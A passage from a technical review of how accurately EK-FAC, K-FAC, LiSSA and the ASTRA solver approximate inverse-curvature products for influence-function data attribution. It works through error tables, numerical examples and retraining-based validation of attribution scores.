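| Gauss-Newton to layer blocks | 6.7 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 26.3 | 8.3 | 47.0 |
| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | 29.6 | −2.3 | 26.8 | 30.4 | 50.7 | 8.7 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2 | 17.6 | 58.1 | 24.0 | 41.0 | 39.2 |

Every column adds up to 100, so the numbers are shares of the total drop, although Hong and colleagues once describe the 71.6 as a fall in percentage points. The shares don't show how large the drop was. The five methods came closer together as training went on, so 47 per cent of the drop at 1,000 epochs may be a smaller loss than 13 per cent of the drop at 10 epochs.

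Hong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that wrong eigenvalues account for most of the error. After 10 and 100 epochs, dropping the eigenvalue correction accounts for about 60 per cent of it. After 1,000 epochs, that share falls to 41 per cent, while the step from exact blocks to EK-FAC accounts for 51 per cent. Once a network has trained for long enough, more of the error comes from the eigenvectors, which the correction does not change, than from the eigenvalues.

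Hong and colleagues found that the leading eigenvectors of each exact block overlapped more with those of the Kronecker eigenbasis as training went on, so this shift does not mean that the eigenvectors got worse. K-FAC's eigenvalues also came closer to the true ones. The error from the eigenvalues probably shrank faster, which left the eigenvectors with a larger share of the remaining error. It's unclear which stage of training best represents a large language model, since developers usually train it on most of its data only once or a few times.

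Replacing the Hessian with $G$ adds almost no error after 1,000 epochs, as the theory predicts for a network that fits its training data. After 10 epochs, the same replacement adds only 3.5 per cent of the error but causes 72 per cent of the drop in LDS. The curvature that $G$ leaves out may therefore matter a lot for attribution early in training. But Hong and colleagues warn that their LDS estimates are less certain early in training and in deep networks, and this result comes from an eight-layer network after 10 epochs. In the same column, replacing the exact blocks with EK-FAC raises the LDS slightly, which could also be chance.

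### What the error measure rewards

The shares of error and of LDS also differ because the two measures respond to different mistakes. Suppose an approximation has the right eigenvectors but estimates a curvature of $\hat\mu$ where the true value is $\mu$. For a gradient along that eigenvector, the error is

$$\Big(\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu}-1\Big)^2.$$

The error is 81 when the curvature estimate is ten times too small but only 0.81 when it is ten times too large, even though the inverse gets the gradient component wrong by a factor of ten in both cases. The measure therefore mostly reflects underestimated curvature. It is unaffected by a wrong curvature estimate in an exactly flat direction, because multiplying by $H$ removes the approximate inverse's component in that direction.

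Multiplying every product by the same constant also counts as an error, although it leaves the ranking of examples unchanged. In the earlier example with four weights, K-FAC halved the curvature of the two weights on which the training examples had gradients. Its error on those gradients is $(2/1-1)^2=1$, the same as returning zero would give, yet their influence scores stay in the right order. Some of K-FAC's large share of the error may likewise not affect the ranking. After 100 epochs, the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounts for 58 per cent of the error but only 24 per cent of the drop in LDS.

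After 1,000 epochs, treating layers as independent causes the largest part of the drop in LDS (47 per cent), followed by removing the eigenvalue correction (39 per cent). Replacing the eigenvectors adds the most error but causes only 9 per cent of the drop.

### Deeper and wider networks

Hong and colleagues also varied the number and width of the layers, training each network for 100 epochs. In each cell of the next table, the first number is the percentage of the error and the second is the percentage of the drop in LDS. The three depths use layers of 16 units, according to the figure captions, although the hyperparameter list starts at 32. The three widths use a depth of one.

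| Step | Depth 1 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 0.1 / 12 | 0.2 / 40 | 3 / 19 | 1 / 12 | 4 / 19 | 9 / 14 |
| Gauss-Newton to layer blocks | 7 / 9 | 9 / 25 | 13 / 26 | 20 / 47 | 22 / 25 | 20 / 43 |
| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | 29 / 34 | 39 / 12 | 27 / 30 | 9 / 10 | 39 / 21 | 26 / 10 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 65 / 46 | 52 / 24 | 58 / 24 | 70 / 31 | 35 / 35 | 45 / 32 |

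Greater depth lowered the LDS and raised the error for every method. It weakened each assumption behind K-FAC. The residual $R$ made up more of the Hessian, a larger share of $G$ lay between layers, and the Kronecker eigenbasis matched the true eigenvectors less well. Eigenvalue correction helped more with depth because K-FAC's eigenvalues got worse faster than EK-FAC's.

Researchers often defend block-diagonal approximations by pointing out that, in cross-entropy classifiers with one hidden layer, the curvature between different units fades during training. Hong and colleagues found that the coupling between layers also weakened slightly during training, but adding layers strengthened it much more, which counts against this argument.

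Width had little effect on the overall error and LDS. The share of the error from each step varied with width, but without a clear trend. At widths of 16, 32, 64 and 128, the step from exact blocks to EK-FAC accounts for 29, 9, 39 and 26 per cent of the error. This variation suggests that the exact percentages depend on the particular network, and that only the broad pattern should be generalized to other models. Dropping the eigenvalue correction was the largest source of error in six of the eight settings and accounted for more than half the error in five.

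Even the broad pattern may not hold for the models people use EK-FAC on. Hong and colleagues did not test convolutional networks or transformers, where weight sharing adds another approximation. They also used an eigenvalue cutoff of $10^{-4}$ instead of damping, which can turn a small error in the estimated curvature into a large error in the inverse. If a direction has a true curvature of 0.00011 and EK-FAC estimates 0.00009, the exact inverse multiplies the gradient component by about 9,100, while EK-FAC's inverse removes it. With damping of $\lambda=0.01$, the two factors would be 98.9 and 99.1.

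### Matching LiSSA while missing the exact product

EK-FAC was level with LiSSA in the PBRF test, yet clearly worse than the exact matrices on the Digits data. These results are compatible, in part because LiSSA itself reaches the exact product only after enough steps. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* derives what happens when it stops early. After $J$ steps with step size $\alpha$, the result is approximately

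$$\Big(G+\big(\lambda+\tfrac{1}{\alpha J}\big)I\Big)^{-1}v,$$

so stopping early has almost the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. Take $\alpha=0.01$, $\lambda=0.01$ and 1,000 steps. The extra damping is then 0.1, ten times the intended amount. The table shows the factor by which the exact inverse and the LiSSA recursion multiply a gradient component, leaving aside the noise from small batches.

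| Curvature | Exact inverse | LiSSA after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 6.1 |
| 0 | 100 | 9.5 |

LiSSA is accurate in the steep directions, but in the flat one its response is less than a tenth of the correct size. If EK-FAC overestimated the curvature in the flat direction as 0.1, its response there would be 9.1. The two methods would then agree closely, but both responses would be too small by a factor of more than ten.

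In the PBRF test, LiSSA ran for as many steps as there were data points, or roughly 500 to 1,000 steps for the two regression datasets. Whether this is enough depends on the step size and the damping, as the table shows.

Errors in flat directions can matter for attribution. The same study ran the plain recursion on MNIST and FashionMNIST classifiers with weak damping ($\lambda=10^{-4}$) and tracked convergence separately in steep and flat directions. The steep directions converged first, but the LDS kept rising as the flatter ones continued to converge. The results also depended heavily on step size, so a poorly tuned LiSSA is an easy baseline to match. Among powers of ten, the best step size was 1 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST and Concrete, and 0.01 for CIFAR-10.

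Small batches can cause a more serious failure by making LiSSA diverge. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, and 99 of its 100 training examples have zero curvature while the other has a curvature of 100. The average curvature is 1, so without damping, a step size of 0.5 would halve the error at every step if each batch contained all the examples. With batches of one example, most steps leave the error unchanged, but the high-curvature example multiplies it by $1-0.5\times100=-49$. On average, the squared error grows 25-fold per step.

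Klochkov and Liu derive a minimum batch size that prevents this, about twice the trace of $G$ divided by its largest eigenvalue. They measure this minimum at about 100 images for ResNet-18 and 30 to 200 tokens for three language models, so a single text sequence is usually enough. They also show that larger batches reduce the error from estimating $G$ on random samples, which extra steps cannot remove. In a test on ResNet-18, scores from batches of 10 settled more slowly than scores from batches of 100 or 200, even when averaged over ten runs to use the same amount of data.

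The PBRF itself is another source of disagreement. Klochkov and Liu compared it with carefully tuned LiSSA for 25 ImageNet training images and 500 test images. For some training images the two agreed, for others both were close to zero, and for the rest both gave large values that did not match. Klochkov and Liu suggest that fine-tuning on the PBRF objective moved the model too far for a quadratic approximation to hold. In such cases even an exact inverse-curvature product would correlate poorly with the PBRF, and a better solver would gain little over EK-FAC.

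The two experiments also tested EK-FAC under different conditions. The PBRF includes damping by definition, which makes errors in very flat directions less important, whereas the Digits experiments used no damping. The PBRF also corresponds to $G$, so a comparison with it doesn't penalise EK-FAC for leaving out the residual $R$, but the Digits experiments used the full Hessian as the reference. The Pearson correlation ignores constant factors, which the direct error measure counts in full.

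### Checks in larger models

In a model with hundreds of millions of parameters, even an approximate reference can be hard to obtain. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* describes several attempts to compute one for the upper layers of a vision-language model, which have about 600 million parameters. With the Hessian, conjugate gradient repeatedly encountered negative curvature and stopped early. The largest influence score rose from 0.19 after 10 iterations to 3.31 after 160, and the two runs shared none of their top ten training examples. With the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the solver did not reliably reduce its error, even with substantial damping.

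With an empirical Fisher matrix built from the gradients of 32 examples instead, the solver was accurate and the rankings were stable. Rankings from matrices built on different examples had a rank correlation of 0.993. But the matrix covered so few directions that its damped inverse barely changed the direction of the query gradient, with a cosine similarity of 0.987 between the gradient before and after. The scores were stable mainly because they were close to a plain dot product of gradients. Stable scores and a small solver error are therefore not evidence that the curvature estimate is good.

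They eventually chose EK-FAC and checked it in small cases where they could build the curvature matrix explicitly, reporting cosine similarities between 0.997 and 0.9996. These are very high, but they are hard to interpret without knowing the damping strength, $\lambda$. Suppose two directions have curvatures of 1 and 0, an approximation estimates 0.5 for both, and the gradient is $(1,1)$. With $\lambda=10$, the exact and approximate products have a cosine similarity of 0.999, even though both curvature estimates are badly wrong. With $\lambda=0.1$, the similarity falls to 0.77. Small cases also don't show how EK-FAC performs on the 600 million parameters for which the other methods failed.

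Some evidence suggests that eigenvalue correction matters less when the gradients are compressed. *Under the Influence* applied K-FAC to compressed gradients in GPT-2-style language models, found that the correction did not clearly improve attribution, and therefore used plain K-FAC for its main experiments. This does not contradict the Digits result, because the factors described the compressed gradients instead of the full ones. The paper also scaled the gradients to unit length after applying the curvature, so a constant factor in K-FAC's eigenvalues could not affect the scores.

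### Mislabelled data

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (a review by Hongbo Zhu and Angelo Cangelosi) sets LiSSA and EK-FAC side by side and then tests whether influence scores can find mislabelled training images. The comparison of the two solvers is purely theoretical. For LiSSA, Zhu and Cangelosi derive an upper bound on the error that shrinks as the number of steps grows. For EK-FAC, they bound the error by

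$$\big\|(\Lambda_{\text{true}}+\lambda I)^{-1}-(\Lambda_{\text{EK}}+\lambda I)^{-1}\big\|\,\|v\|,$$

where $\Lambda_{\text{true}}$ and $\Lambda_{\text{EK}}$ contain the true and the fitted eigenvalues. They conclude that EK-FAC's error is "significantly smaller than that of LiSSA for large models", because EK-FAC needs no iterative refinement.

The bound does not support this conclusion because it assumes that $G$ has the same eigenvectors as EK-FAC's approximation. In that case, the curvature that EK-FAC measures along each eigenvector would be the true eigenvalue, and the error would be zero apart from sampling noise. The assumption therefore excludes the two errors that EK-FAC cannot correct, which come from using the wrong eigenvectors and from omitting the curvature between layers. In the Digits experiments, these made up 59 per cent of the total error after 1,000 epochs. EK-FAC saves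 time by avoiding iterations, but this also leaves its error fixed, whereas more steps and larger batches can reduce LiSSA's error.

Zhu and Cangelosi changed 10 per cent of the training labels to wrong ones and retrained the models. They used small convolutional networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST, a ResNet-50 for flower photographs, and a vision transformer for food photographs. They ranked the training images by self-influence and counted how many of the wrong labels appeared among the top 10 to 50 per cent. They take the results to suggest that influence functions could find labelling errors automatically in large datasets. They also ranked the MNIST images with their original labels and judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabelled or ambiguous.

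They do not state which solver produced these scores, so we can't tell from the experiment whether EK-FAC or LiSSA finds wrong labels more reliably. Finding wrong labels is also an easy test of a curvature estimate. Self-influence contains the training gradient twice, and a wrong label usually produces a large gradient unless the model has memorised it. If a two-class model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the squared gradient with respect to the logit is 0.0001 with the correct label and 0.98 with the wrong one. A curvature estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of almost 10,000 to hide that difference, so even a crude approximation could do well.

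## Using EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solver

Unlike EK-FAC, an iterative solver such as LiSSA can reduce its error by taking more steps, but it is slow. Its step size has to be small enough for the steepest direction, and steps that small make almost no progress in the flattest directions.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, by Andrew Wang, Elisa Nguyen and colleagues, describes an algorithm called ASTRA, which runs the iterative solver but uses EK-FAC to rescale every step, so that flat directions get larger steps than steep ones. This rescaling is called preconditioning, and K-FAC was originally used for it in training.

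### The update rule

Rewritten so that $r$ itself approaches the solution of $(G+\lambda I)\,r=v$, one step of LiSSA is

$$r_{k+1}=r_k-\alpha\big[(\tilde G_k+\lambda I)\,r_k-v\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\tilde G_k$ comes from a fresh batch of data. The bracket is the residual, the amount by which the current $r$ fails to satisfy the equation. ASTRA multiplies the residual by EK-FAC's damped inverse:

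$$r_{k+1}=r_k-\alpha\,(\hat G+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(\tilde G_k+\lambda I)\,r_k-v\big].$$

Here $\hat G$ is the EK-FAC approximation, and $\tilde\lambda$ is a separate damping constant, which Wang and colleagues set equal to $\lambda$ in their experiments.

Suppose the solver starts from $r_0=0$ with $\alpha=1$. The bracket is then $-v$, and the first step gives

$$r_1=(\hat G+\lambda I)^{-1}v,$$

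which is the EK-FAC answer. In practice, ASTRA starts from this vector directly. Each later step multiplies $r$ by the real curvature of a batch, including the curvature between layers, and corrects whatever mismatch it finds. Apart from noise caused by the small batches, $r$ stops changing only when it solves the exact equation. Errors in $\hat G$ therefore affect how fast ASTRA gets there, but not where it ends up.

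For example, take two directions with curvatures of 100 and 0.01, which EK-FAC estimates as 80 and 0.03. With $\lambda=0.01$, $\alpha=1$ and a gradient component of 1 in each direction, the steps give:

| Step | Steep direction | Flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (EK-FAC) | 0.0125 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.0094 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 0.0102 | 43.8 |
| 7 | 0.0100 | 49.6 |
| Exact | 0.0100 | 50 |

The plain solver would diverge here with a step size above 0.02. With a step size of 0.01, its response in the flat direction would be only 2 after 200 steps, and it would need about 23,000 steps to come within 1 per cent of the exact value.

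ASTRA can also fix errors that eigenvalue correction cannot. In the earlier example, where two weights always had the same pseudo-gradient, EK-FAC gave an influence of 0 and the exact value was $-4.9$. With $\alpha=1$, ASTRA reaches $-0.24$ after two steps, $-3.5$ after 50 and $-4.9$ after 200. It takes this many steps because EK-FAC's rescaling helps least where its eigenvectors are wrong. Here it divides by 4.1 in both of the directions that matter, instead of by 8.1 in one and 0.1 in the other.

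A step size of 1 can make the solver diverge. If the earlier network with one weight per layer had eight layers, all with weight 1, the curvature in the direction that raises all the weights together would be 8. EK-FAC would estimate it as 1 because it ignores the coupling between layers. With little damping, each step of size 1 would then multiply the error in that direction by about $-7$, while each step of size 0.1 would shrink it to about a fifth.

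### The added cost per query

Each step needs one curvature product on a batch and one application of the EK-FAC inverse. Grosse and colleagues note that applying the K-FAC inverse takes about as much computation as backpropagation when the batch size is close to the layer width. In the MLP layers of GPT-2, whose matrices measure 768 by 3,072, rotating a gradient into the eigenbasis and back takes as many multiplications as passing 7,680 tokens through the layer. Wang and colleagues used batches of 8,192 tokens for this model, so applying the inverse adds about one forward pass of computation to a curvature product that already requires several.

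They ran ASTRA for 300 steps per query on GPT-2 and 200 on their other models. On GPT-2, this requires curvature products on 4,800 sequences, about one pass through the 4,656-sequence training set. On MNIST, it requires about eight passes. They describe the extra computation per query as small relative to the total for EK-FAC influence.

That holds when someone searches a large corpus for a few queries, because computing gradients for ten million training sequences takes far more work than 4,800 curvature products. It doesn't hold for many queries on a small dataset. EK-FAC fits its factors once and can score a hundred queries in a single pass over the training gradients, while ASTRA needs a separate run for each query. ASTRA also doesn't reduce the work of handling the training gradients, which *LoRIF* (2026), a study of attribution over large datasets, describes as a separate bottleneck.

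### Seven settings and 41,000 retrained models

To test whether a more accurate product gives better attribution, Wang and colleagues computed the LDS in seven settings. In each, they drew 100 random halves of the training set and retrained the model 10 to 100 times on each half to average out the randomness of training.

| Dataset | Model | Training examples | Damping $\lambda$ | Retrained models |
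|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Concrete | Fully connected | 896 | 0.0017 | 10,000 |
| UCI Parkinsons | Fully connected | 5,280 | 0.00091 | 10,000 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 6,144 | 0.0052 | 5,000 |
| FashionMNIST | Fully connected | 6,144 | 0.0052 | 5,000 |
| FashionMNIST-N | Fully connected | 6,144 | 0.10 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 | 3,072 | 0.014 | 5,000 |
| WikiText-2 | GPT-2, fine-tuned | 4,656 sequences | 0.011 | 1,000 |

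In FashionMNIST-N, 30 per cent of the images have random labels and training stops after three epochs, so the model has not converged. Each setting's LDS is an average over about 100 queries. EK-FAC and ASTRA covered the same layers (for GPT-2, only the MLP layers) and used the same damping, so the two methods differ only in how accurately they solve the equation.

ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every setting. With a single trained model, its LDS was around 0.5 in many settings. Averaging the scores from ten models trained with different random seeds (ensembling) often raised it to about 0.6. ASTRA also improved SOURCE, an attribution method that follows the course of training.

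The largest improvement was on ResNet-9, the only convolutional network in the test. Wang and colleagues report an LDS of 0.6 for ensembled ASTRA and 0.25 for EK-FAC. They attribute the gap to the extra assumptions that K-FAC makes for convolutions. However, they do not say whether the 0.25 comes from one model or ten, so part of the gap may come from ensembling rather than from a better solver.

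Using the same damping for both methods keeps the comparison controlled but may put EK-FAC at a disadvantage. Martens and Grosse suspected that K-FAC needed strong damping in training to make up for its inaccuracy, and the same could be true in attribution. Wang and colleagues took their damping values from the derivation of SOURCE instead of tuning them for either method. Tuning $\lambda$ for EK-FAC might have narrowed the gap.

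### Why ensembling helps ASTRA more

Ensembling raised ASTRA's LDS more than EK-FAC's. On FashionMNIST, much of ASTRA's advantage appeared only after ensembling. Wang and colleagues suggest that randomness in training limits both methods' accuracy on that dataset until ensembling averages it out.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the true influence varies across subsets with a variance of 1, and the randomness of a single training run adds noise with a variance of 3. Suppose also that EK-FAC adds an error with a variance of 1, which stays the same for every model. The correlations between the scores and the true influence are then:

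| | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Exact product | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Product with the EK-FAC error | 0.45 | 0.66 |

Averaging ten models cuts the noise to a tenth but does not reduce the EK-FAC error, so the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.22. A comparison based on a single model can therefore understate how much a better solver helps.

### How fast it converges

On one query from each of four datasets, ASTRA usually converged in under 200 steps, while the plain solver made slow progress. Among powers of ten, the best step size for ASTRA was 0.01 on all four datasets, but the best step size for the plain solver varied by dataset.

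ASTRA still needs some tuning. In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues set the step size to $0.01\lambda$ for ResNet-9, $\lambda$ for GPT-2 and $0.1\lambda$ for the rest.

The product can also be inaccurate even after the LDS has levelled off. At a step size of 0.01, 200 steps remove practically all the error in directions where EK-FAC's damped curvature is ten times too small, but only 18 per cent where it is ten times too large. Longer runs might therefore still change the scores, particularly by correcting the product in flat directions whose curvature EK-FAC overestimates.

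Conjugate gradient usually needs fewer steps than LiSSA when it can use exact curvature products, but it works poorly with the noise from small batches. Its speed also depends on how much the curvature varies between directions. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) shows that K-FAC avoids this second problem in a linear regression where K-FAC's form is exact. K-FAC's relative error stayed at 0.8 per cent with 10, 100 and 500 parameters, even though the Hessian became harder to invert as the number grew. K-FAC isn't guaranteed to be this accurate for a neural network, and ASTRA's later steps are meant to compensate for that.

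### Early stopping as hidden damping

The extra damping of $1/(\alpha J)$ that comes from stopping LiSSA early follows from the formula for a finite geometric series. After $J$ steps, the solver multiplies a gradient component with curvature $\mu$ by

$$\frac{1-(1-\alpha(\mu+\lambda))^J}{\mu+\lambda}\approx\frac{1-e^{-\alpha J(\mu+\lambda)}}{\mu+\lambda}.$$

In a steep direction the exponential vanishes, which leaves the correct factor, $1/(\mu+\lambda)$. In a very flat direction with weak damping, the factor is about $\alpha J$, however large the correct response may be. The simpler expression

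$$\frac1{\mu+\lambda+1/(\alpha J)}$$

has the same two limits, and in between it is at most 23 per cent below the exponential form.

The hidden damping can be large even after a long run. For Mistral 7B, Klochkov and Liu's estimate of the largest eigenvalue limits the step size to roughly $1/5{,}600$. At that step size, running 5,000 steps, as Koh and Liang did, would add about 1.1 to the damping. That is about a fifth of $\lambda$ if $\lambda$ is 5, but 110 times $\lambda$ if $\lambda$ is 0.01.

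### What happens without the flat directions

In their experiment with weak damping ($\lambda=10^{-4}$) on MNIST and FashionMNIST, Wang and colleagues also tested whether flat directions matter for attribution. They sorted the directions of the Kronecker eigenbasis by their EK-FAC eigenvalues, kept only those with eigenvalues above 0.1, and computed the LDS from the part of the product that lay in those directions. They then lowered the threshold to 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, adding flatter directions each time.

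Keeping only the steep directions lowered the LDS substantially. ASTRA's rescaling also made the flat directions converge much sooner than they did with the plain solver.

If flat directions carry useful information, errors in EK-FAC's small eigenvalues can harm attribution. Suppose a direction's curvature is 0.0001 and EK-FAC estimates it as 0.001. With damping $\lambda=10^{-4}$, the correct response is 5,000, but EK-FAC gives 909. With $\lambda=0.0052$, the value in the main MNIST experiment, the correct response is 189 and EK-FAC gives 161, so the same error has little effect. The low-curvature experiment used damping about 50 times weaker than the main one, so its results may overstate the importance of flat directions at the usual strength.

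The test used EK-FAC's own directions because computing the true eigenvectors would have taken too much compute. This only partly weakens the conclusion. EK-FAC measures the actual curvature along each of its directions, apart from sampling noise, so a direction with a tiny eigenvalue really is flat. Steep directions, however, can combine into a flat one. In the example with two coupled weights, each weight has a measured curvature of 4, but moving them in opposite directions has no curvature. The sets of steep directions may therefore have included some flat combinations, and the test can't show how much those matter.

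Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict this one. They studied compressing gradients with a random projection before inverting the curvature matrix, and proved that the necessary size of the compressed gradients depends on the effective dimension, the sum of the weights $\mu_k/(\mu_k+\lambda)$ that damping gives to the directions. One can therefore discard directions with curvature far below $\lambda$ and still reproduce the damped influence score.

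The two results use different measures, since Hu and colleagues measure distance from the damped score, while the LDS measures agreement with retraining. Strong damping makes the score easy to reproduce by suppressing the flat directions, but it also suppresses any information they carry about retraining. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the projection error was lower with strong damping, but the LDS was usually highest at an intermediate value. Their proofs cover K-FAC, and they describe the extension to EK-FAC as an open problem.

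### Beyond GPT-2

Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA on models no larger than GPT-2, whereas Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to a model with 52 billion parameters. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) ranks EK-FAC and ASTRA together as the most faithful of the main large-scale approximations, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits ASTRA with better inverse-Hessian-vector products and less tuning. Both judgements come from overviews of existing methods.

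In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared attribution methods on a larger model but did not include ASTRA. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of the correct documents that EK-FAC ranked at the top fell from 0.70 to 0.45.

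Yu and colleagues got large improvements without changing the curvature estimate. The gradient of the usual loss shrinks towards zero on tokens that the model predicts confidently, even if those tokens state the relevant fact. They replaced the log-probability in the loss with the log-odds, which removes this effect, and averaged the scores of only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With a plain dot product of gradients, which uses no curvature matrix, these two changes raised the share of correct documents among the top results from 0.01 to 1.00 in one model. The choice of loss can evidently matter more than the accuracy of the inverse-curvature product for finding documents that state a fact.

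## How well EK-FAC scores predict retraining

An EK-FAC influence score can fail to predict retraining even if the curvature approximation is accurate, because the influence formula is a first-order estimate, assumes that training reached a minimum, and doesn't account for the random initial weights and data order of each training run. ASTRA reduces the curvature error, but *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* reports an LDS of about 0.5 for single models in many settings, so other causes probably account for much of the remaining error.

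### What an exact inverse product gets wrong

In a linear regression with one weight, where the Hessian is trivial to invert exactly, deleting an example that supplies half of the total curvature still moves the weight twice as far as the influence formula predicts. The formula uses the curvature of the full training set, which the deletion halves. In general, deleting an example that supplies a fraction $h$ of the curvature moves the weight $1/(1-h)$ times as far as predicted.

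The same error arises when an LDS test removes half of the data at once. If every subset loses about half of the curvature, the estimates are all too small by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. If some subsets lose more curvature than others, the ranking can be wrong.

A first-order estimate can also miss an effect entirely. Suppose the query loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$ and the trained model has $\theta^*=y$. The query gradient is then zero, so every training example gets a score of zero. But retraining on any subset that shifts $\theta$ raises the loss.

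Stopping training early causes a different error. Influence functions describe how the minimum would move, but a model whose training stops early may never get close to it. Suppose training runs for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, and reweighting an example adds 1 to the gradient at every step. The table shows how far the final parameter moves and what the influence formula predicts.

| Curvature | Actual shift | Influence, no damping | Influence, $\lambda=0.1$ |
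|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 100 | 9.1 |

As with LiSSA, a damping of $1/(\text{learning rate} \times \text{number of steps})$, here 0.1, roughly reproduces the effect of stopping early. With a much weaker damping, such as $10^{-8}$, the prediction in the flattest direction stays at about 100, even if the solver is perfect.

### Randomness between training runs

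Training the same network twice on the same data gives two different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* therefore treats the trained model as a random draw and examines how removing data changes the distribution of models that training can produce. According to the summary in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, the framework allows several measures of that change, including the shift in the mean and the Wasserstein distance, which depends on the whole distribution.

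The choice of measure matters because data can affect the spread of outcomes without affecting their average. Suppose an output is always 0.5 when a document is in the training set. Without the document, it is 0 in half of the runs and 1 in the rest. The mean doesn't change, so a score that predicts the change in the mean should be zero, although the document makes a large difference to any particular model. An LDS test that averages several retrained models per subset measures only the mean.

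Even for the mean, randomness lowers the score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out by how much. Let $\nu$ be the variance between models trained on the same subset, divided by the variance of the mean output across subsets. If one averages $R$ retrained models per subset, the measured correlation is

$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\nu/R}},$$

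where $\rho$ is the correlation with the true mean. (The formula is for the ordinary Pearson correlation. The rank correlation falls by a similar amount.) A method that predicted the mean perfectly would have $\rho=1$, so the formula also gives the highest score that such a method could expect. The table applies it to the median noise ratios that Vary and colleagues measured.

| Task and model | Noise ratio $\nu$ | 1 retraining | 5 retrainings | 20 retrainings |
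|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Noise matters most for the CIFAR-10 image classifier, which was trained from scratch. With one retraining per subset, even an almost perfect method could score an LDS of only 0.4 on CIFAR-10, but it would score higher on QNLI, a text classification task that used a fine-tuned BERT model. The diffusion experiments had a similar limit, since even an actual retrained model scored only 0.21 to 0.50.

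Averaging over thousands of queries doesn't remove this noise. Each retrained model supplies the outputs for all queries, so an unusual training run can affect many outputs at once.

### What the 2026 validation study shows about EK-FAC

To test their formulas against retraining, Vary and colleagues trained 40 models on each of 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, for a total of 12,000 models. They did the same for a small MNIST classifier. For QNLI and WikiText-2, they trained 20 models on each of 400 random halves of each dataset. The tests used 2,000 queries per task, except for WikiText-2, which had 481.

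The EK-FAC scores were computed with Kronfluence, using sampled labels and a damping of $10^{-8}$. They came from separate models trained on the full data: 30 each for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, 20 for QNLI and 10 for WikiText-2. For GPT-2, the scores covered all 48 linear layers in the transformer, including those in attention.

On WikiText-2, EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models had an LDS of 0.464 with five retrainings per subset, close to the published value of 0.468. By the formula above, removing the remaining retraining noise would raise this only to about 0.48. Averaging has also reduced the noise in the scores, so most of the remaining gap to a perfect LDS of 1 must come from errors that averaging doesn't remove, such as the curvature approximation, the first-order formula and the assumption of convergence. The study doesn't separate these errors.

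It was mainly meant to measure the LDS with less compute. With at least two models per subset, one can estimate the noise variance from the differences between them and subtract it. Suppose we average the outputs of two models trained on each subset, and these averages have a variance of 2.5 across subsets, while the outputs of individual models trained on the same subset have a variance of 3. Averaging two models reduces the noise variance to $3/2=1.5$, so the variance of the true mean is $2.5-1.5=1$. A measured correlation of 0.4 then becomes $0.4\times\sqrt{2.5/1}\approx0.63$.

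For a single EK-FAC model on CIFAR-10, this correction with two retrainings per subset removed much of the bias that remained after averaging 20 retrainings per subset without it. Reproducing the usual score from five retrainings takes between a fifth and a half as many models with the correction. A similar calculation predicts how much ensembling will help. On WikiText-2, forecasts from two attribution models came within 0.005 of the measured LDS for the larger ensembles tested.

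The rank correlation is also biased when there are few subsets. If the Pearson correlation is 0.5 and the data are Gaussian, the rank correlation should be 0.48, but with ten subsets it averages 0.44. With 100 subsets, the bias is 0.004. In a test with TRAK scores on CIFAR-10, correcting this bias made the estimate from 32 subsets as accurate as the uncorrected estimate from 96.

An LDS depends on how many models are retrained and how many are used for attribution, as well as on the method, so scores from papers with different set-ups cannot be used to rank methods. None of this is evidence against EK-FAC or influence functions.

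### SOURCE: following an example through training

Unrolling follows an example's effect through the training run, so it doesn't need to assume convergence. Each time the optimizer uses the example, it shifts the parameters in proportion to the example's gradient. Every later step with learning rate $\eta$ and curvature $H$ multiplies that shift by $I-\eta H$. Exact unrolling needs the parameters at every step, which takes a lot of memory. When Bae, Lin and colleagues wrote *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), they knew of no exact unrolling on a model with more than 300,000 parameters.

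Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average curvature $\bar G_\ell$ and the average gradient $\bar g_\ell$ of the example as constant within each segment. If segment $\ell$ has $K_\ell$ steps at learning rate $\eta_\ell$, removing the example changes the final parameters by about

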